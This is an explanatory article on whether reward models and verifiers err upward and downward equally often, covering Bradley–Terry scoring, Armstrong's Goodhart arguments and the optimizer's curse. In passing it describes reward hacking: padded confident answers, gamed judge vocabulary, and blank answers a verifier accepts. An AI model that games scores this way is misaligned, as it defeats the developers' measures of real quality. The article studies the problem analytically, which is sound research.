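# Do Reward Models Overvalue and Undervalue Equally Often? Priors over the Direction of Reward-Model Errors

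## What does it mean for a reward model to overvalue or undervalue an output?

A reward model is a learned function that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers use one when they cannot write down a rule for what makes an output good, as with summaries, advice or open conversation. People compare outputs, and the reward model learns to predict which ones they choose. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgement to train the AI system or pick among its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which is a program or model that accepts or rejects an output, for instance by checking it against an answer key or a set of tests.

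Both kinds of scorer rate some outputs too high and others too low. A researcher who has not yet measured these errors needs an expectation about their direction. The simplest is a symmetric prior, a probability distribution that gives equal probability to upward and downward errors of the same size. To judge that assumption, we must first define "too high", because scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero.

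### Learning scores from comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described a method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that much later work on language models follows. They showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the human choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, extends the method to a broad range of instructions. Its labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

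The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. It supposes that each output y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. If one answer has reward 2 and another has reward 1, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that people will choose the first answer about 73% of the time, since σ(1) is about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training fits the scores to recorded choices. The loss for each choice is −log σ(score of the winner − score of the loser), so with scores of 2 and 1 it is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if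 the labeller chose the second. Adjusting the model to lower the average loss spreads the scores until their gaps match how often people agree.

The fit rests on assumptions that people often break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between rewards matters, and judgements are independent and don't depend on who is judging. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the "reward" behind their choices partly summarises their disagreement.

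### Selection and training

The simplest way to use a trained reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. A developer samples N outputs for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The other main use changes the AI model itself. Viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, that model is the policy, written π. In reinforcement learning the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π_ref, and so maximise

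average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the original policy's. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

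KL divergence also measures optimisation pressure, meaning how far selection or training pushes outputs towards high scores. For best-of-N it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000 samples, for which the bound is about 10. It also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach comparable gains, so KL divergence is a better measure of pressure within one method than between the two.

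### The error and its sign

Write r* for the true reward, the value an output really has by the standard the designer intends, and r̂ for the score. The error is

e = r̂ − r*

Here, the error is the reward model's score minus the true reward, so a positive error is an overvaluation and a negative error is an undervaluation. Papers differ on the sign. Wahi (2026) uses the same definition in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, while Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) subtract the score from the true reward in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the true reward as the score plus the error in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which makes a positive error an undervaluation. But they then warn of optimisation moving towards outputs with large positive errors, which makes sense only if a positive error is an overvaluation.

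Nobody observes r* directly. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic experiment in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for the humans. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels, so they could measure the gap between a smaller model's score and the gold score for any output. Outside such experiments, someone has to choose what r* measures, and what counts as an error depends on that choice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier mistakes, gives the example of a correct final answer reached through faulty steps. Accepting it is right if r* measures whether the answer is correct, but is an overvaluation if r* measures whether the reasoning is valid.

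When the reward is yes or no, a verifier can make only two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive (r̂ = 1, r* = 0, e = +1), or reject a correct one, which is a false negative (r̂ = 0, r* = 1, e = −1). Any error on a wrong output therefore overvalues it, and any error on a correct output undervalues it. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

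"Symmetric" can therefore mean equal error rates or equal numbers of errors. A verifier that returns the wrong verdict on a random 10% of outputs, whether or not they are correct, has equal error rates. But if 80 of every 100 outputs are correct, it will on average reject 8 correct ones and accept 2 wrong ones, and if only 20 are correct, it will reject 2 and accept 8. The numbers of errors are equal on average only when the policy is right half the time. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) account for this when measuring skew in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. They expect symmetric noise to give a ratio of under-reward to over-reward of p/(1 − p), where p is the policy's accuracy, and they count only departures from that ratio as skew.

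### Why comparisons leave the sign open

Overvaluing is harder to define for a learned reward model because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the predicted preference. The higher-scored answer has a 73% chance of being preferred whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 7 and 6. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the shift can even differ by prompt, since any function of the prompt can be added to the scores without affecting how well they fit the comparisons. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

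The invented example below shows how this affects the sign of the error, using the true rewards and scores of four answers to one prompt. The last column is the difference between score and true reward after each is shifted to average zero across the four answers.

| Answer | True reward | Score | Error | Error after adding 5 to every score | Error after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 | +4.6 | 0.0 |
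| B | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | +4.4 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | −0.1 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +4.9 | +0.3 |

The reward model undervalues all four answers on the raw scores, overvalues all four after the shift, and overvalues some and undervalues others after centring. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so best-of-4 always returns A.

Adding 5 to every score also makes no difference to reinforcement learning. Under the KL penalty, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r̂(x, y)/β). The added 5 multiplies all of these terms by exp(5/β), and this factor cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a group of outputs drawn for the same prompt from each output's reward, so the 5 cancels there too.

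Developers therefore set the zero by convention, and their conventions differ. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labellers' demonstrations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) instead adds a small penalty during training that pulls the mean score towards zero. According to *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025), most open-source implementations subtract the mean score of a calibration dataset and divide by its standard deviation. Some methods set a separate zero for each prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts the score of a reference answer, while *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces each answer's score with the share of the starting policy's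 answers that it scores higher than.

If the true reward and the score are both centred to average zero on the same outputs, the mean error on those outputs is zero however good or bad the reward model is. Gao and colleagues, for example, recentred both their gold model and their trained models so that the starting policy's outputs averaged 0 on each. A different reference group would change the signs of the errors again. Centring the table on answers A and B alone changes the error on A from 0 to +0.1 and the error on C from −0.1 to 0.

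The unit of measurement raises a similar problem. Doubling every centred score in the table would make the good answers look overvalued and the bad ones undervalued, without changing the ranking. Bradley–Terry supplies a unit, since the difference between two scores is meant to equal the log odds that one output is preferred to the other. But that unit is correct only if the labels have the right amount of uncertainty. Gao and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring output as the winner, which made the trained models overconfident, so they had to rescale the scores afterwards.

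A yes-or-no verifier's scores, 0 and 1, have agreed meanings, but training by comparison within a group brings part of the problem back. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, regardless of their other features. Wrong outputs then earn 0.2 on average and correct outputs 0.9. If the two error rates are swapped, they earn 0.1 and 0.8. The difference is 0.7 in both cases, and subtracting the group average leaves only that difference for the policy to learn from. It equals Youden's index J, the rate of accepting correct outputs minus the rate of accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi note that this result is exact when training subtracts the group mean, and that also dividing by the group's standard deviation, as is common in GRPO, introduces another factor.

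The zero point matters when someone uses a score in absolute terms, such as showing users only answers that score above a fixed threshold. It also matters when developers apply a nonlinear transformation to the scores before training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues flatten the gains above a "good enough" level, and because the effect depends on where that level lies, they set it with a reference score. For harmlessness, they use the score of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, they use an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores among 64 sampled answers. When zero is set at the reference score, a positive score means that the model rates the answer above the reference.

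### What survives a change of zero

The difference between two errors does not depend on where zero is set. Answer D's error exceeds answer B's by 0.5 in every error column of the table, so the model overvalues D relative to B in each case. The difference between two policies' mean errors is likewise independent of the zero point. Wahi suggests reporting the trained policy's mean error minus the starting policy's, which distinguishes an initial offset in the scale from an error that optimisation has increased.

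Centring also leaves the shape of the error distribution unchanged, and that shape affects whether a model overvalues and undervalues "equally often". Suppose a prompt has 100 answers, 99 with an error of −0.1 and one with an error of +9.9. The mean error is zero, yet the model undervalues 99 of the 100 answers. Adding a constant to every error would not make this distribution symmetric. Even after centring, then, a symmetric prior still assumes that large upward errors are no more common than large downward ones.

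Finally, errors differ in whether they depend on what is in the output. Gupta and Joshi call a verifier's error random if it depends on nothing about the query or response except whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on a property such as format or a keyword. A policy can learn to produce the property behind a systematic error, but random errors have no such property for it to learn.

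Systematic overvaluation allows reward hacking, in which an output gets a high score without the quality the score was meant to measure. In his book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives the examples of long, confident answers that are no more helpful and rare tokens repeated because they happen to raise the score. In a case Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

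Formal definitions of reward hacking require more than overvaluation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) require that optimising the score lead to poor true reward. They call a score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A score equal to the true reward plus 5 is unhackable by this definition, though it overvalues every output. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the score must have been a reasonable stand-in for the true reward to begin with, since a policy trained on the negative of the true reward does badly but isn't reward hacking.

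### Three separate questions

Whether reward models err equally in both directions is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

A reward model may tend to undervalue arbitrary outputs, meaning outputs that nobody has picked for their score. For example, a string-matching checker with "1/2" in its answer key may reject "0.5", and a checker with many such gaps undervalues ordinary correct answers.

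Optimisation tends to select outputs that the reward model overvalues. If sixteen answers are equally good and only their errors differ, best-of-16 returns the one with the highest error, which is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse.

Overvaluing an output can do more harm than undervaluing one. A policy can learn to submit blank answers if the verifier accepts them, whereas it loses one useful training example when the verifier rejects a correct proof.

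## Does knowing nothing about the errors justify treating both signs as equally likely?

Someone who can see a reward model's scores but knows nothing about its errors has no obvious reason to expect overvaluation rather than undervaluation, so giving the two equal probability seems natural. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considers this assumption in a blog post, *All I know is Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Armstrong argues that an agent with a symmetric prior over the errors should maximise the score anyway.

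### From a symmetric prior to maximising the score

The agent wants true reward but can calculate only the score. Since e = r̂ − r*, the true reward is the score minus the error, and the expected true reward of a policy π is

E[r* | π] = E[r̂ | π] − E[e | π]

Armstrong treats e as a function that assigns an error to every possible outcome, and places a probability distribution over such functions. The distribution is symmetric if every error function is as probable as its negative. Each function under which the score overvalues π by 3 then has an equally probable counterpart under which the score undervalues π by 3. These errors cancel, so E[e | π] averages to zero over the prior for every policy. Each policy's expected true reward therefore equals its expected score, E[r̂ | π], and the policy with the highest expected score also has the highest expected true reward.

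The claim is that no other policy has a higher expected true reward than maximising the score, given what the agent knows. The score may still be inaccurate, and maximising it may turn out disastrously, depending on which error function is the real one.

The prior has to balance errors given the score, since errors that balance given the true reward behave differently under selection.

In Armstrong's example, the owner of a nail factory wants nails, but the score is the number of straight pieces of metal. The "mirror goal" is twice the number of straight pieces minus the number of nails. The figures below are invented.

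| Plan | Straight pieces (score) | Nails | Error if the owner wants nails | Mirror goal | Error if the owner wants the mirror goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | 100 | 90 | +10 | 110 | −10 |
| Expanded production | 200 | 150 | +50 | 250 | −50 |
| All metal into plain rods | 1,000 | 10 | +990 | 1,990 | −990 |

An agent that gives each goal a probability of one half expects true rewards of 100, 200 and 1,000 from the three plans, the same as their scores. It therefore chooses the rods. If the owner wants nails, they get 10 instead of the 90 that normal production would have made.

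*All I know is Goodhart* argues that nobody is likely to want the mirror goal. People who worry about Goodhart's law assume that the true goal resembles "nails" and not "twice the metal minus the nails", so they already don't treat e and −e as equally likely.

### Every harmed goal has a mirror image

Armstrong made the reflection general in a later post, *The reverse Goodhart problem*. The two posts use the letters U and V in opposite senses. In the earlier one U is the true reward, V is the score, and W = U − V, so W is −e. In the later one V is the true reward and U is the score, and the mirror goal is V′ = 2U − V. Written with r* and r̂, the mirror goal is

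r*′ = 2r̂ − r*

and the score's error with respect to it is r̂ − (2r̂ − r*) = r* − r̂ = −e. Reflecting the goal reverses the sign of every error. Where the score is nearly accurate, r* and r*′ are nearly equal, so past experience of ordinary outputs cannot tell them apart. They separate under optimisation. If the score rises by 1 while r* rises by 0.5, the mirror goal rises by 1.5. If r* instead falls by 0.5, the mirror goal rises by 2.5.

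The post uses this to separate two claims that are often grouped together as Goodhart's law. The first is that maximising the score raises the true reward less than maximising the true reward would, which is close to a tautology. The second is that maximising the score hard enough eventually lowers the true reward. This is false for many pairs of goal and score, because whenever it holds for r* it fails for r*′. Anyone who expects the second kind of failure must know something about the true goal that distinguishes it from its mirror image. Armstrong's *When Goodharting Is Optimal* (2020) lists some candidates, including that the true goal may be hard to optimise and may have diminishing returns.

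### What the principle of indifference can supply

The principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named in 1921, holds that alternatives have equal probability if we know no reason to prefer one to another. It would make both signs equally likely if we have no reason to favour either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes Keynes as "no friend of the principle".

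The standard difficulty with treating alternatives as equally likely is that the resulting probabilities depend on how we describe the alternatives. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube's side is half a foot or less. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives 1/2. Cubes with sides of half a foot or less have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so spreading probability evenly over face areas gives 1/4. Spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

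The same can be done with rewards. Suppose an output scores 100. If its true reward is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the errors cancel and the expected true reward is 100. But a researcher who knows nothing about the errors could just as reasonably assume that the true reward is equally likely to be half or double the score, which is symmetric in log reward. The true reward is then 50 or 200, with an expected value of 125, so the score undervalues the output on average.

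This choice of scale matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry model can be written in terms of either rewards or strengths. An output with reward r has strength s = exp(r), and the chance that the first output beats the second is s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). Suppose the estimated reward is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The true strength is then either 0.37 or 2.72 times the estimate, which averages 1.54 times. A prior that is neutral about rewards therefore implies that strengths are undervalued on average, even though both forms give identical predictions about human choices.

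Rescaling the score and the true reward together keeps the sign of each error, as long as the new scale preserves the order of values, so an overvalued output remains overvalued. Errors that were too high as often as too low therefore stay that way, but errors that cancelled on average may no longer cancel, and Armstrong's argument depends on the cancellation. In the nail factory, suppose each doubling of output is worth the same to the owner, so that value grows with the logarithm of the amount. With each goal still at one half, the average logarithms for the three plans are 4.60, 5.27 and 4.95, so the agent now prefers expanded production to the rods.

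A defender of the symmetric prior can reply that the scale is not arbitrary. Decision theory requires a scale on which the designer is indifferent between a gamble and a guaranteed outcome equal to the gamble's average, which leaves only the zero point and the unit to choose. A symmetric prior stays symmetric when these change in the same way for both the score and the true reward. This is a good reply, but it requires knowing how the designer weighs gambles, which can't be learned from comparisons between pairs of answers.

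A similar problem is that the probabilities depend on how we divide up the alternatives. Norton's *Problems for Probability* retells Keynes's case of a book whose cover we have not seen. If we treat red and not red as equally likely, red has a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue, for an impossible total of 3/2. With reward models, a researcher could list four things that might inflate a score (length, flattery, a confident tone, a favoured keyword) and two that might lower it (an odd format, an unfamiliar method). Treating the two signs as equally likely gives overvaluation a probability of 1/2, but treating the six causes as equally likely gives it 2/3.

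The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring equal probabilities only where a transformation leaves the problem the same. For reward errors, the relevant transformation replaces every error e with −e. On this account, a symmetric prior is right if nothing we know about rewards distinguishes overvaluing from undervaluing, and we have to check that condition rather than assume it.

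Norton agrees with Keynes that we should treat two possibilities alike if we have no reason to prefer either, but denies that this always means giving them equal probabilities. On Norton's view, in complete ignorance "too high" deserves the same support as "not too high", and also as each of its own two parts, "too high by at most 1" and "too high by more than 1". No probability distribution can satisfy all these equalities. The first gives "too high" a probability of 1/2, so its two parts must add up to 1/2 and cannot each be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other critics would use a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1. An agent that used that full range for the owner's goal would value the rods at anywhere from 10 to 1,990 and normal production at anywhere from 90 to 110, and could not rank them. Eva's *Principles of Indifference* keeps a version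 of the principle but bases it on comparisons of confidence. Being no more confident of one sign than the other does not by itself imply that the average error is zero.

### When cancelling is reasonable

The closest parallel to Armstrong's argument is a defense of indifference in ethics. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across a road. The delay changes who meets whom that day and eventually which children people conceive, and the effects over later centuries may matter far more than the help itself. But for any such remote effect, there is no more reason to think that helping would cause it than that walking on would. Greaves concludes that the remote effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on, and defends indifference in cases like this despite the paradoxes.

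The effects cancel only in expectation. If they behave like independent steps of +1 or −1, the average distance of their total from zero grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 80 after 10,000 steps. An unforeseeable effect can therefore determine how a decision turns out even though it was irrelevant to making the decision, and the same is true of the error in the nail factory.

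Greaves does not extend the defence to what she calls complex cases. *Summary of Cluelessness by Hilary Greaves* describes these as choices where we have some reason to think one act's unforeseen consequences will be systematically better, and some reason to think the same of the other's. Indifference does not apply because the reasons on each side are different and nothing makes them equal in weight.

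Reward models look more like the complex case. Some raters favour confident answers, which is a reason to expect overvaluation, and some answer keys omit correct alternatives, which is a reason to expect undervaluation. A researcher who knows of both is uncertain about the net direction, but not ignorant in the sense that the principle of indifference requires.

### Scales with a top and a bottom

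On a bounded scale, the room for error in each direction depends on the score, whatever humans value. If both the score and the true reward run from 0 to 10, an output that scores 10 cannot be undervalued, because no true reward is higher. An output that scores 9 can be undervalued by at most 1 but overvalued by as much as 9. The asymmetry is reversed for outputs with very low scores.

A prior that is symmetric at every score must therefore allow only smaller errors as the score nears either end of the scale. At a score of 9 it allows no error larger than 1, and at 10 it allows none. A researcher who adopts this prior out of ignorance has in effect assumed that the top score is always right, and optimisation pushes outputs towards that score. If the researcher instead expresses ignorance about the true reward, by treating every value from 0 to 10 as equally likely whatever the score, the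 expected error is the score minus 5, which is +4 at a score of 9 and +5 at 10.

The reflection argument also fails when rewards are bounded. If an output has a score of 10 and a true reward of 2, its mirror-image reward is 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is above the top of the scale. In the extreme case of a yes-or-no verifier, the verdict alone determines the sign of any error.

This point applies only if the true reward has the same limits as the score. An AI judge that marks essays out of 10 may give 10 to an essay that deserves 12 by the designer's standard, so the top score is too low. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no fixed maximum, so the point applies more directly to verifiers and judges with marking scales.

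### Is the mirror goal a fair comparison?

The most common complaint in the comments on *The reverse Goodhart problem* is that the mirror goal, 2r̂ − r*, is rigged. People use a score because they cannot measure what they want. They pick one that has agreed with their goal in the past, but by Goodhart's law it will probably stop agreeing near its maximum. The mirror goal keeps agreeing with the score only because the score is part of its definition. Another commenter compares this to drawing the bullseye after shooting.

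Armstrong replies that r* is also twice the score minus r*′, so each goal is the mirror image of the other. Since the score is easy to define, the two goals are almost equally hard to define. They also share the score as a proxy. Neither complexity nor the use of a proxy can then explain why we expect harm in one case and not in the other, and Armstrong concludes that the explanation must be something we know about human values. A commenter disputes that the two goals are similarly complex. If the score is GDP and the goal is human flourishing, the mirror goal is "twice GDP minus human flourishing", which is plainly more complicated.

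By Bayes' rule, how far we should believe in each goal, given the score, depends on how probable the goal was beforehand and how likely someone with that goal would be to end up with that score. The shooting comparison concerns the second factor, since someone with the mirror goal would probably not have ended up with a score that served it so well. Armstrong's point concerns the first, since hardly anyone wants a large amount of metal that isn't nails. Both factors count against the mirror goal, and neither comes from ignorance.

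But a slight preference for the ordinary goal is not enough to change the agent's choice. With the nail factory's figures, the agent keeps choosing the rods until it is about 93% sure that the owner wants nails. Up to that point, the small chance of 1,990 outweighs the likely loss.

One comment in the thread gives a reason to expect overvaluation that makes no special claim about human values. Two quantities are normally unrelated unless something ties them together. A powerful optimiser moves far from familiar situations, and agreement between score and true reward in those situations is no reason to expect agreement elsewhere. The score stays high because the optimiser keeps it high, while the true reward falls back to its average. Suppose typical outputs score 1 and have a true reward of 1, and optimisation finds one that scores 9. Under a symmetric prior over the error, we should expect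 its true reward to be 9. But if the score is unrelated to true reward in this unfamiliar region, we should expect a true reward of 1 and an error of +8.

So a symmetric prior over errors assumes considerable confidence in the score. It implies that, on average, the true reward rises as much as the score does, however high the score goes. The commenter's version has exceptions where something links the two. An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons keep rising together under heavy optimisation because physics connects them, at least until the object collapses into a black hole. GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing" keep rising together because GDP is part of both.

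### Conservative scores and fragile values

Armstrong also gives examples of undervaluation that do not rely on building a goal from the score. Suppose someone cares about average welfare but uses the welfare of the worst-off person as the score. The lowest value can never exceed the average, so on a common scale the score never overvalues anything. If two people's welfare goes from 4 and 6 to 10 and 30, the score rises from 4 to 10 while the average rises from 5 to 20. The error grows from −1 to −10, so the optimisation has done more good than the rise in the score suggests.

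More generally, a score that flattens out as the true reward rises will tend to undervalue the best outcomes. For example, r̂ = 1 + ln r* matches the true reward when r* is close to 1, but it gives 3.3 when the true reward is 10 and 5.6 when it is 100, an error of −94.4. One commenter finds such examples suspicious, because anything that maximises the logarithm of a quantity also maximises the quantity, at least when outcomes are certain. The objection is fair about the size of the gap, which a change of scale would remove. But it also confirms Armstrong's main point that a score can be badly wrong and still lead the optimiser to the best result.

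The welfare example is less secure. A policy that takes two people from 4 and 100 to 5 and 5 raises the score from 4 to 5 but cuts the average from 52 to 5. The sign of a conservative score's error is known, but optimising the score can still make things worse.

*The reverse Goodhart problem* uses the fragility of value to explain why people expect harm from most scores. This is the idea that an outcome can lose most of its worth if it lacks just one of the things we care about. Suppose an answer has four qualities, each marked out of 10, and its true reward is the lowest mark. A score that averages the four marks can overvalue the answer but never undervalue it. An answer marked 6, 6, 6 and 6 has a score and a true reward of 6, while one marked 10, 10, 10 and 0 has a score of 7.5 and a true reward of 0.

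This is the worst-off example with the roles exchanged. Errors lean upwards when people's standards are more demanding than the score, and downwards when they are less demanding. Armstrong adds that fragility and the harm it causes are much weaker if the score's variables are smoothed minimums of the original qualities, so that a low mark on one quality already lowers the variable. Fragility is therefore a stronger reason to expect overvaluation when the score adds up separate merits than when it already penalises the lack of any one of them.

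### A condition for harm that survives rescaling

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth asks what we must assume to conclude that maximising a proxy does harm. The paper describes the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. With limited resources, maximising the proxy eventually drives the omitted features to their minimum. Whether that is bad depends on the utility function.

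Neth's answer is a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than at the start. In one example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and the highest attainable happiness is about 4.25, with beauty at 0. The condition holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3, and maximising the proxy lowers true utility from 6 to about 4.25. With the same goal and proxy but a start of 2 each, the condition fails and true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25.

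Armstrong's reflection shows where the asymmetry comes from. The mirror goal in this example is twice happiness minus the sum of happiness and beauty, which is happiness minus beauty. It treats beauty as bad, so losing all of it is an improvement, and Actual Balance fails. Accepting Neth's condition means making a value judgment that people want at least some of what the proxy leaves out. The judgment is modest, and most people would accept it about a reward model.

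Actual Balance also avoids the rescaling problem. Neth proves that it still holds under any change of scale that keeps outcomes in the same order, so if it holds for utility, it also holds for log utility. A researcher needs to know only how the states rank, whereas using a symmetric prior also requires knowing the sizes of the differences between them.

### How much does expecting harm tell the agent?

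Having shown that a symmetric prior leads to maximising the score, *All I know is Goodhart* asks what happens if the agent learns one further fact, namely that maximising would do harm. Let π₀ be a default policy and π* the policy that maximises the score. The new fact is that the default gives the higher true reward:

E[r* | π₀] > E[r* | π*]

Replacing r* with r̂ − e and rearranging gives

E[e | π*] − E[e | π₀] > C, where C = E[r̂ | π*] − E[r̂ | π₀]

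The error must grow by more than the score does. C cannot be negative, since π* has the highest score available. In the nail factory, the score grows by 900 between normal production and the rods. The error grows by 980 if the owner wants nails, which meets the condition, but falls by 980 if the owner wants the mirror goal, which doesn't.

The condition rules out more than half of the symmetric prior. It can never hold for both an error function and its negative, and it holds for neither when the error changes by less than C in either direction. Mild overvaluation does not meet the condition. If the error grew by 300 while the score grew by 900, the true reward would still rise by 600, and maximising the score would do no harm. The remaining error functions have an average well away from zero, so the agent should maximise the score minus that average error. Armstrong observes that the condition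 becomes stricter for more powerful agents. If the factory could produce 10,000 straight pieces, the error would have to grow by more than 9,900.

A commenter on the post objects that this restricts the agent very little, because the new fact concerns only π₀ and π*. The agent can still choose another policy with nearly as high a score. How much it has learned about that policy depends on how strongly errors are correlated across policies. Suppose errors at different plans follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and equal variance, and the agent learns that the error for the rods is 990. For another plan with a score of 980, the expected error is 990 times the correlation between the two errors. If the correlation is 0.9, the expected error is 891 and the plan looks worth only 89. If the correlation is zero, the expected error is still zero, and the agent goes ahead with a plan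 that may be just as bad.

One commenter agrees that "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information", and the post says that the agent will need other knowledge to find a good goal. The commenter suggests extending the assumption of harm to every policy whose score is too high, but suspects that this may be a complicated way of describing an agent that settles for a good-enough score. Another commenter asks how an agent that knows only the score could form a distribution over the score's errors, since that requires knowledge of the true reward that the score does not contain.

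## If errors are balanced to begin with, which way do they lean once the highest score is chosen?

Armstrong's agent expects no disappointment from the highest-scoring policy, because its prior balances the errors at every score. Most people who call a measurement unbiased mean instead that the errors balance at every level of true quality. For instance, a fair examiner gives essays of equal quality marks that are too high about as often as too low. The highest mark in the pile still tends to be too high, and more so when there are more essays.

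### The optimizer's curse

*Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of an auction for an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bids $10 plus a random error and is as likely to bid $2 too much as $2 too little. No bidder is biased, but the winner has probably bid too much. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the general effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. An analyst estimates the value of several options, without bias, and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, that option turns out to be worth less than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over directly to reward models. Let c be the output with the highest score and b the output with the highest true reward. By definition,

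r̂(c) ≥ r̂(b) and r*(c) ≤ r*(b)

Subtracting the true rewards from the scores gives

e(c) ≥ e(b)

So e(c), the error on the chosen output, is never smaller than e(b), the error on the truly best one. If errors average zero whatever the true rewards are, then e(b) averages zero and e(c) averages zero or more. The average of e(c) is above zero if errors ever change which output is chosen. The proof does not require errors to be normally distributed, independent or equal in size.

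Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of it error. With ten such options, it averages 1.54. The average error is largest when the options are equally good and shrinks as their true values move apart. If the three are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average error on the chosen one is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average error is 0.07. A simulation mistake in the 2006 paper made the average error shrink much too quickly, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed it in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

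Picking the highest estimate can still be a good decision, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The curse is that the estimate of what the choice will deliver is too optimistic. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest one remains the best bet.

### How much of a high score is error?

Suppose true rewards and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the sum of the two. Because they vary equally, error makes up half of a high score on average.

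| Outputs compared | Average highest score | True reward of that output | Error on that output | Chance that the error is positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | +1.09 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | +1.77 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | +2.29 | 99.9% |

In this example, the chance that the scorer has overvalued the highest-scoring of N outputs is N/(N + 1), as the last column shows. So a reward model that overvalues and undervalues arbitrary outputs equally often overvalues the highest-scoring of 100 outputs about 99% of the time.

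Choosing the highest score still raises the true reward, which averages 1.77 for the chosen output and 0 for an output picked at random. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with observing that, in normally distributed examples like this one, picking the highest score is still the best strategy for getting a high true reward.

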